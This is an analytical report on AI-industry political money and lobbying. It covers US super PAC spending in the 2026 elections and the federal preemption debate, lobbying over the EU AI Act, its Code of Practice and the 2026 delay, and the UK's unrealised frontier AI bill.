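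The bipartisan National Governors Association took a similar position. On 22 November it asked Congress to handle risks of national and international scope and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would let Washington regulate frontier models while states regulated most uses of AI. Fiefia favours much the same arrangement.

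A federal floor would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as most bills do, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Trump could then veto it. The companies would also have less reason to support a federal law that left California's and New York's stricter rules in place. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive. Fiefia planned to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

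## What did AI money buy in the 2026 American elections?

In 2025 Congress refused to block state AI laws, which gave supporters of blocking them a reason to try to change who sits in Congress. Two opposing networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws.

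The donors' money could have changed who won, bought them access to the winners, or deterred legislators from proposing AI rules. Election results are direct evidence only about who won.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Its main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as donors. These donors gave as individuals, although people often call the network OpenAI's.

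Public First is centred on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with ties to three super PACs. Anthropic gave the group $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money can help campaigns indirectly by covering salaries and policy advertising, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

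Both networks can also use money from undisclosed donors, one through Public First Action and the other through Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that such groups don't have to disclose their total spending until they file an annual tax return, though their campaign advertisements and gifts to super PACs leave a public record. For example, the pro-Trump group Innovation Council Action claimed in March 2026 to have $100 million, but almost three months later Transformer could find no sign that it had spent anything.

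Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### A strategy borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and used the rest to punish opponents. In 2024 it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, according to The Argument. Both lost. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given large sums to both groups (Duong, 2026).

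Most of the advertisements don't mention the industry that paid for them. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that both AI networks preferred subjects such as immigration, Donald Trump and health care. A voter who sees an attack ad about immigration may never learn that its target wrote an AI bill, but other legislators will know. The ads can therefore work as a threat to those legislators even if voters have no opinion about AI or disagree with the donors.

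The crypto industry's own results in Congress were mixed. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. But the industry's larger goal, the CLARITY Act, which would set rules for crypto markets, stalled in September 2026 because it could not get 60 votes in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*.

### How much did they spend?

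Published totals for the AI networks range from about $50 million to $140 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Amount | Whose money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future and affiliates | Money raised by April 2026, by the network's own account |
| $75.1 million | Leading the Future | Industry contributions listed in a tracker of federal recipients |
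| $50.7 million | Both networks | Spending on congressional primaries |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Spending on the midterms |
| More than $63 million | Public First | Spending on the midterms, by the group's own account |

The first figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the second from Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, the third from Sledge and the fourth from Stan. The last two appear in a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished after the election.

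The $140 million is the least reliable guide to what the network could spend, because NDTV Profit describes it as money "committed", and some promised money never arrived, including a second gift of $25 million that Brockman withdrew. In January, Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings of the super PAC and its affiliates. Part of the difference may be money held by the nonprofit arm. Totals from the filings can also count transfers twice, such as the $20 million that the main super PAC sent to its affiliates in the second quarter of 2026.

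The two networks' spending totals add up to at least $117 million, well above the tracker's $79 million for all AI super PACs. The tracker covers only congressional races, so it misses state races such as Florida's race for governor, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. The networks' totals may also include policy advertising and running costs.

Public First's figure is harder to check. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million of Sledge's total for Public First. Neither network spent much on most general-election races. Federal records of direct campaign spending therefore seem to account for well under half of the $63 million.

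### Why a win rate says little

Bloomberg counted 41 winners (85%) among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races undecided, and 10 winners (59%) among the 17 Public First backed. These win rates don't show which network had more effect, because a candidate who would have won anyway counts as a success.

The first two rows of the table below are Bloomberg's counts. The split between safe and contested seats is invented, as is the number of contested seats each network's candidates would have won without its help.

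| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Safe seats, all won (invented) | 38 | 4 |
| Contested seats won, given that split | 3 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| Contested seats won without the money (invented) | 3 | 4 |
| Seats the money changed | 0 | 2 |

On these assumptions, the network with the much higher win rate didn't change who won any seat, while the other changed who won two. Different assumptions would reverse the result. Judging the money's effect requires knowing how many candidates would have won without it, which can't be determined from a win rate.

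Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

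Leading the Future also favoured safe seats in the November elections. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The networks spent most of their money on primaries, which can be close even in safe seats. In a district that no Republican can win, spending that decides the Democratic primary also decides who goes to Congress.

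By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Many were incumbents, who usually win. Public First may have a better claim to have affected a result in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a primary challenge after one of its super PACs spent $1.6 million to help her. But in a close race, almost any large expense could have made the difference, so it is hard to credit the result to any one of them.

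### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, a candidate who had co-written the RAISE Act. Estimates of the spending on his side vary. Sledge reports a total of $21.3 million for both networks, which leaves about $13 million for Public First, while NDTV Profit and Stan put its share at $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured AI safety.

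Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores may not have been the reason he lost. Lasher was the expected winner and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin sympathises with Bores, and his account omits the millions that Public First spent supporting Bores. The attacks could have made Bores famous and still lost him the few thousand votes he needed to win.

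The industry gained little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres. On election night, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Former White House adviser Dean Ball later wrote, in a post quoted on Encode AI's website, that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

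The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. After the race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he then backed out of giving a second $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Wiener, Rutinel and South Carolina

Two candidates who had written state AI laws won seats in the House with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's 2024 law. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener. Both victories can be explained without AI money, since Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for years and Rutinel was a Democrat running in a swing district in a very good year for Democrats. The House will now have two members who have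 written AI statutes and defended them against industry lobbying.

The largest AI-funded effort in a competitive general election was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Graham won only 46.5% of the vote. Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

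The industry's support did not necessarily cause her defeat. Most of the money arrived in the final weeks, when she was already in trouble, and donors often give to a candidate because she is losing. Republicans also lost statewide races in Texas, where AI super PACs were not the main spenders. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

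In the closest races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of their AI money did. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including several whom Public First had supported because they favoured safeguards. Republicans faced angry voters whether or not they wanted stricter AI rules.

### What voters thought about AI

By election day, public opinion had turned strongly against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. By Stan's count, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Common Dreams cites an earlier Heatmap poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%, a swing of 49 points in a year.

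*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives examples, including Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate from Ohio although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. These candidates campaigned on the issue because they thought it would help, and a poll can't show how they would have done without it.

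Disliking AI also doesn't necessarily mean voting on it. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Yet when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. Concern grew after the summer's cyberattacks, but the questions also measured different things, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about rent.

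This public mood limited what the networks could buy. A super PAC can most easily change a legislator's position on subjects that most voters ignore, such as crypto. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg that on AI, legislators would fear voters much more than the industry's spending. He wants more regulation, so he has a reason to encourage that belief. Sam Altman had less reason to agree, but in October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

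### Does the money buy access?

The best evidence that donors get more access comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, the group found about a dozen members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office, then asked the office for a meeting. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had co-sponsored the bill.

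The researchers grouped similar legislators, then randomly assigned each office to receive one of two versions of a meeting request. One described the people who wanted to meet as constituents, and the other revealed that they were donors. All of them were in fact donors, so the two sets of offices differed only in what they had been told. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors.

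Random assignment addresses a problem that undermined most earlier research. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who share their views, so donors would get more meetings even if the money had no effect.

The experiment still has limits. Most requests failed to reach anyone senior. According to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of offices, at most four, offered the member or the chief of staff when they expected ordinary constituents. The invitation may also have suggested that a group with donors cared more about its bill. A meeting is only an opportunity to persuade, so the study doesn't show that anyone changed a vote.

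In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors must get access much more easily than the ordinary people in their study. That is probably true, but the largest AI companies already had hundreds of lobbyists and could reach the president directly, so a super PAC's money may buy them few extra meetings. It could do more for a newer advocacy group such as Public First.

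The donors' other gifts may also have bought more than the networks did. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Citation Needed's tracker lists Trump as the candidate who received the most, with $183 million from crypto and AI sources combined. But the White House was reportedly displeased that donors were giving to Leading the Future, because it also supported Democrats. Giving to one party can damage relations with the other. After the election, with Democrats about to control both chambers, crypto executives were trying to repair relations with the party, including Brown's allies.

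Leading the Future's candidates have not all adopted its views. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to what the donors want. The new Congress has yet to vote on anything, so these statements are the only evidence.

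Even a little access could help the industry when it only needs to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 60-vote rule also helps Public First block preemption, the law it most wants to stop.

### Did the threat keep legislators quiet?

Deterrence might be the most valuable effect for the industry, since a super PAC could frighten many legislators for the cost of attacking one. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Legislators who promoted AI rules could expect support from Public First, but also attacks from Leading the Future if they hadn't consulted the industry. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says Leading the Future meant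 to intimidate lawmakers.

There is little evidence that anyone responded as the donors wanted. According to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), operatives in both parties privately named Leading the Future as one of three forces that every campaign must take into account in a competitive primary. The operatives were anonymous and spoke before the network had spent most of its money. No legislator appears to have said publicly that the threat made them drop an AI bill, and no reporter has identified a legislator who dropped one for that reason.

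Several legislators kept supporting AI regulation despite political pressure. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, refused to drop his transparency bill when the White House pressed him, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign, and won a state senate seat. Lasher still supported AI regulation after seeing what happened to Bores. Wiener and Rutinel moved up to Congress. These careers suggest that the Bores campaign did not make supporting AI rules look politically fatal.

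But all four had publicly committed themselves before they faced the test, so they were the people least likely to give in to a threat. The more likely target is a legislator with no record on AI, a difficult primary ahead and a draft bill. If she shelves it, there is nothing for her opponents to attack or for reporters to write about.

Researchers could look for such legislators indirectly, by checking whether members who faced competitive primaries sponsored fewer AI bills than other members after August 2025, when Leading the Future announced its plans. They would have to allow for growing public hostility to AI, which gave the same members a reason to sponsor more. Interviews with aides about bills that were never introduced would also help, particularly if the aides could produce drafts.

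Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Members of the next Congress who are thinking of sponsoring AI bills in 2027 therefore already know that they could become targets, and they also know that Bores nearly won.

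## How did lobbying shape AI rules in Brussels and London?

Europe has no super PACs, so companies that want to influence its AI rules rely mostly on meetings, position papers and friendly governments. Unlike the United States, the European Union has a comprehensive AI statute, the AI Act. Companies began lobbying on it before the first draft appeared in April 2021 and were still lobbying when the EU postponed part of it in 2026.

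The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each write amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions agree on one text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. For technical products, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then write detailed standards that companies can follow to show they comply. Outsiders can lobby at every stage. A company that fails to persuade Parliament can also lobby its own government, which has a seat in the Council.

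### OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as law enforcement and hiring, and left most others alone. General-purpose models had no obvious place in this scheme because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed regulating such models regardless of their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

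In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Perrigo (2023) obtained the white paper through freedom of information requests and published it with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wanted to scrap an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit.

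The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 no longer included the amendment. It created a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties than high-risk systems, and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group.

OpenAI's request is dated and the text matches it, so the company probably had some influence. But Google and Microsoft had made much the same argument, and some conservative members of Parliament agreed with it for their own reasons. Axel Voss, a German member, complained in March 2023 that a similar proposal would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had written the paper because European policymakers asked for its views.

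Perrigo contrasts the white paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation in 2023. The two do differ, but the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences.

### France, Germany and Italy turn against the rules

By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were considering a top tier of duties for the most capable models, including regular outside audits. At a meeting on 9 November, French, German and Italian officials spoke against any regulation of foundation models. Tech Policy Press reported that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Later that month the three governments circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact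 on future AI regulation*, 2023). Companies that broke the codes would have faced no penalty at first.

France had reversed its position in 18 months, under the same president. In that time, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and three French researchers had founded Mistral AI, which hoped to compete with OpenAI. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, funded by SAP and Bosch. Fortune (2023) attributed Germany's position more to Aleph Alpha than to any goodwill towards American firms.

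Mistral and Aleph Alpha had remarkable access to policymakers for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, reported that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had said "we need more regulation" in 2022, while he was President Macron's digital minister. By October 2023 he was warning that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, 12 times between June and November 2023.

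In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked Germany to regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves, and Germany then argued for this in Brussels. Stanislas Polu, the founder of a French AI company, dined with Macron alongside Mistral. He wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

Polu's remark deserves some suspicion because he was a lobbyist describing his own success. The French and German governments had their own reasons to listen. In June, Macron had promised €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany was close to doubling its public spending on AI research. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main French and German industry federations also opposed the two-tier plan. The start-ups probably supplied arguments to officials in Paris and Berlin who already wanted to agree, as lobbyists often do in Washington.

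In February 2024, two months after the final deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing looks suspicious, but Mistral had an obvious interest of its own in lighter rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, even argued that regulating models would lead to regulatory capture by American companies.

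### What each side got

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators reached a deal that kept two tiers of rules. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Commission can add models trained with less computation if they are just as capable.

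The table compares some of the main demands with the Act. The Google, Microsoft and Meta demands come from position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government for *Byte by byte* (2023).

| Who asked | Demand | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Met |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Exemptions for minor uses in education and hiring | Largely met |
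| Microsoft, 2023 | No compulsory independent experts | Met: developers may do their own testing |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Largely met: developers document energy use |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Mostly refused: a public summary of training data |
| Google, October 2023 | No special tier for advanced models | Refused |
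| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Rules for applications, not models | Refused, but with light duties for most models |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, initially without penalties | Mostly refused: binding duties with fines, though codes help to show compliance |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2023 | No escape by declaring a model unsuitable for high-risk uses | Met |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2023 | A new EU agency for AI | Partly met: an AI Office inside the Commission |

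Companies won changes to particular clauses but failed when they asked for no rules on models at all. Even so, the start-ups didn't necessarily lose. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold for the heavier duties when the deal was done, so those duties fell on Mistral's largest competitor. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine.

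Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for Big Tech. That description is fair if the outcome is compared with Parliament's June 2023 text, which put risk-assessment duties on every foundation model, but wrong if it is compared with the three governments' paper or the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no duties designed for such models.

Later events have somewhat weakened the industrial argument for a lighter Act. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025, well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped building major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only serious contender. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so they can't have held the others back.

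### The safety organisations

The Future of Life Institute was the most visible safety group in Brussels. In July 2023 it asked negotiators to keep duties on the developers of general-purpose systems and to create an AI Office (Future of Life Institute, 2023). When the three governments proposed self-regulation, it published *Protect the EU AI Act*, which argued that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law. The institute also runs a widely used website about the Act, so even people who disagree with the institute may get their information there.

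According to a summary by NEWS.am, Politico reported that the institute had influenced some of the Act's most disputed provisions and had won several arguments against Google and Microsoft. The surviving rules on models are consistent with this, but the institute had many allies. More than 50 experts and organisations, led by researchers at the AI Now Institute and elsewhere, had signed a brief in 2023 against exempting general-purpose AI. Most of Parliament also wanted rules on foundation models, and its negotiators had walked out over them.

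In Brussels, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms defended the same provisions. Their alliance is some evidence against the view that the two groups must compete for attention, but it did not end their disagreement. *Byte by byte* argues that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted from existing harms.

The final compromise is also close to what some safety advocates had recommended. In an interview in *AI Act* (Visser 2023), Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, a German group concerned with AI risks, argued for strict rules on only the strongest models. The Commission had already proposed two tiers, so he was defending an idea that negotiators knew.

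### Has anyone measured lobbying success on the Act?

Political scientists usually measure lobbying success on EU laws by placing each group's position, the original proposal and the final text on a scale, then checking whether the text moved towards the group's position. For the AI Act, the result depends heavily on the starting point. On an invented scale where 0 means no rules on models and 10 means Parliament's June 2023 text, Mistral sits at 1, the Future of Life Institute at 9 and the final Act at 5. The Act therefore moved towards the Institute if the starting point is 0, but towards Mistral if it is Parliament's text.

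| Starting text | Mistral's distance, before and after | Institute's distance, before and after | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 (0) | 1, then 4 | 9, then 4 | Future of Life Institute |
| Parliament, June 2023 (10) | 9, then 4 | 1, then 4 | Mistral |

The same final text makes either side the winner. Even a fair starting point would only show whose wishes came true, not why.

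*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used responses to the Commission's public consultation to compare what companies and other groups wanted. This laid the groundwork for studying how far the Act met those preferences, which the paper did not measure.

The closest thing to an answer is a careful undergraduate thesis from Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025). Wang traced the decisions from June 2022 to December 2023 through drafts, position papers and meeting records, and concluded that European start-ups influenced the final compromise more than the American giants did. In his account, EU lawmakers resisted the giants until June 2023 and gave way after the start-ups got their own governments involved. The start-ups had private channels to those governments, seemed more credible as sources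 of information, and shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

Wang's account fits the timing of the French and German reversals. It fits OpenAI's white paper less well, because Parliament had already dropped the amendment that OpenAI disliked. Tracing events in one case also can't show what France would have done if Mistral had not existed.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are short and vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Following the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't must show another way that it obeys the law. Lobbying therefore resumed over the Code's details.

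More than 1,000 interested parties came forward, and the Commission admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that the many other participants outweighed the developers. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the conclusion of Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". These complaints can both be true, since a company can be one voice among hundreds in the formal process and still get private meetings. The American government was also pressing the Commission. Its mission to the EU sent a letter against the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

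The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not dictate the whole text, though Meta could have rejected the Code even if lobbying had already weakened it.

One change between drafts of the Code shows why it is hard to assign responsibility. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. In the final Code, the compulsory list covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and developers have more discretion over other risks. Companies may have wanted a shorter list, but the final one also closely resembles the concerns of the AI safety community, and the drafters included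 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of catastrophe. The Commission published three earlier drafts, so researchers could compare them with the companies' dated comments, as they can for the California bills.

### Who asked for the delay?

The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. BeBeez reported that the signatories included founders of Mistral and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst had brought the coalition together. In a separate letter a few days earlier, dozens of European start-ups had also asked for a pause.

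The Commission at first ruled out a pause, but in November 2025 it proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

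The companies got less than they had asked for. They had also wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but those had begun in August 2025 as planned. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI built into products such as medical devices. It also added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent.

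Much of the delay occurred because CEN and CENELEC had not finished the technical standards that companies would need. Officials had expected the work to take up to three years. Without the standards, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what the law required, so even a regulator with no sympathy for industry might have postponed the deadline.

But companies have considerable influence over those standards. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies keep dedicated standards teams, while most nonprofits can't spare the time. Consultants can join without revealing their clients. This is one person's account, and it concerns the standards' content, so it isn't evidence that companies delayed them.

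European leaders were also worried about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wrote an influential report for the Commission in 2024 on Europe's economic weakness, and a year later he recommended pausing the high-risk rules. His support gave a delay credibility that a letter from Mercedes-Benz could not. At the same time, the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules, which gave the Commission a diplomatic reason to soften them.

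Five large American companies, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power. That total covers many laws besides the AI Act. On the other side, more than 133 civil society organisations and experts urged the Commission not to reopen the Act, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, but they failed to stop the delay.

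The European companies' letters probably helped to get a pause considered, since they came before the Commission changed its mind. The late standards better explain why Parliament and the Council both accepted the pause, although they disagreed about much else in the Act.

### What the Brussels meeting counts measure

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society groups and one was with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns for less corporate access, so it had a reason to look for this imbalance, but it based its count on meetings that officials had disclosed.

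The organisation published the count in November, so the total doesn't cover the whole year. Industry's share comes to 87%, but the organisation later gave 78% for 2023 without explaining the difference. A change of method seems more likely than a real shift, which would have required at least 11 more meetings by the end of the year, nearly all with groups outside industry.

Either way, the count misses a lot. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, added the Commission's management-level meetings to its lobbying database only in April 2025 (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*). The records also contain little about what people discussed. The European Commission has replied to the EU's ombudsman about a complaint that officials do not always keep minutes of high-level meetings with lobbyists.

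The events of 2023 show why a count of meetings measures access rather than effect. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year up to 12 October, two-thirds of them with industry. Although 225 of the meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June, Parliament adopted the strictest rules on foundation models of the three institutions. The change that helped industry most came from Paris and Berlin, and a Brussels count leaves out lobbying there. For example, Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers are not among the 97 meetings.

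An imbalance between corporate and civil society lobbying is also normal in Brussels, so it can't explain what was unusual about AI. Euronews (2026) reported that a later study of 16 Commission departments found that 90% of lobbying meetings involved corporate interests and 8% involved civil society.

### The British bill that has not appeared

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No frontier AI bill has followed. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not list one, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill.

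Industry had far better access to UK ministers than its critics did between October 2024 and December 2025. lgonza and a co-author went through official disclosures for that period and found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings, about five a week at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology alone. At that department, which leads on AI policy, they counted 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined made 28 appearances.

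The compilers, who have ties to ControlAI, used these figures to show what its parliamentary campaign faced. They admit that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The 8.7 to 1 ratio counts voices, not meetings. With 28 non-industry voices, it implies about 244 from industry, or 272 in all. That is fewer than the department's 314 meetings, so the compilers must have left some meetings out of the ratio. Official disclosures also omit special advisers and informal contacts, where industry's advantage could be larger or smaller.

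These figures are consistent with companies having talked ministers out of the bill, but they don't show what anyone asked for, and several other explanations are at least as good. The government had made economic growth its priority and wanted American investment in data centres. It also wanted good relations with the Trump administration, which objected to foreign rules on American technology companies. A bitter dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work made any AI bill harder to pass, because members of both Houses would have tried to amend it. The government's reluctance wasn't new either. In November 2023 the Conservative minister for AI had said that Britain would not regulate in the short term, for fear of harming innovation.

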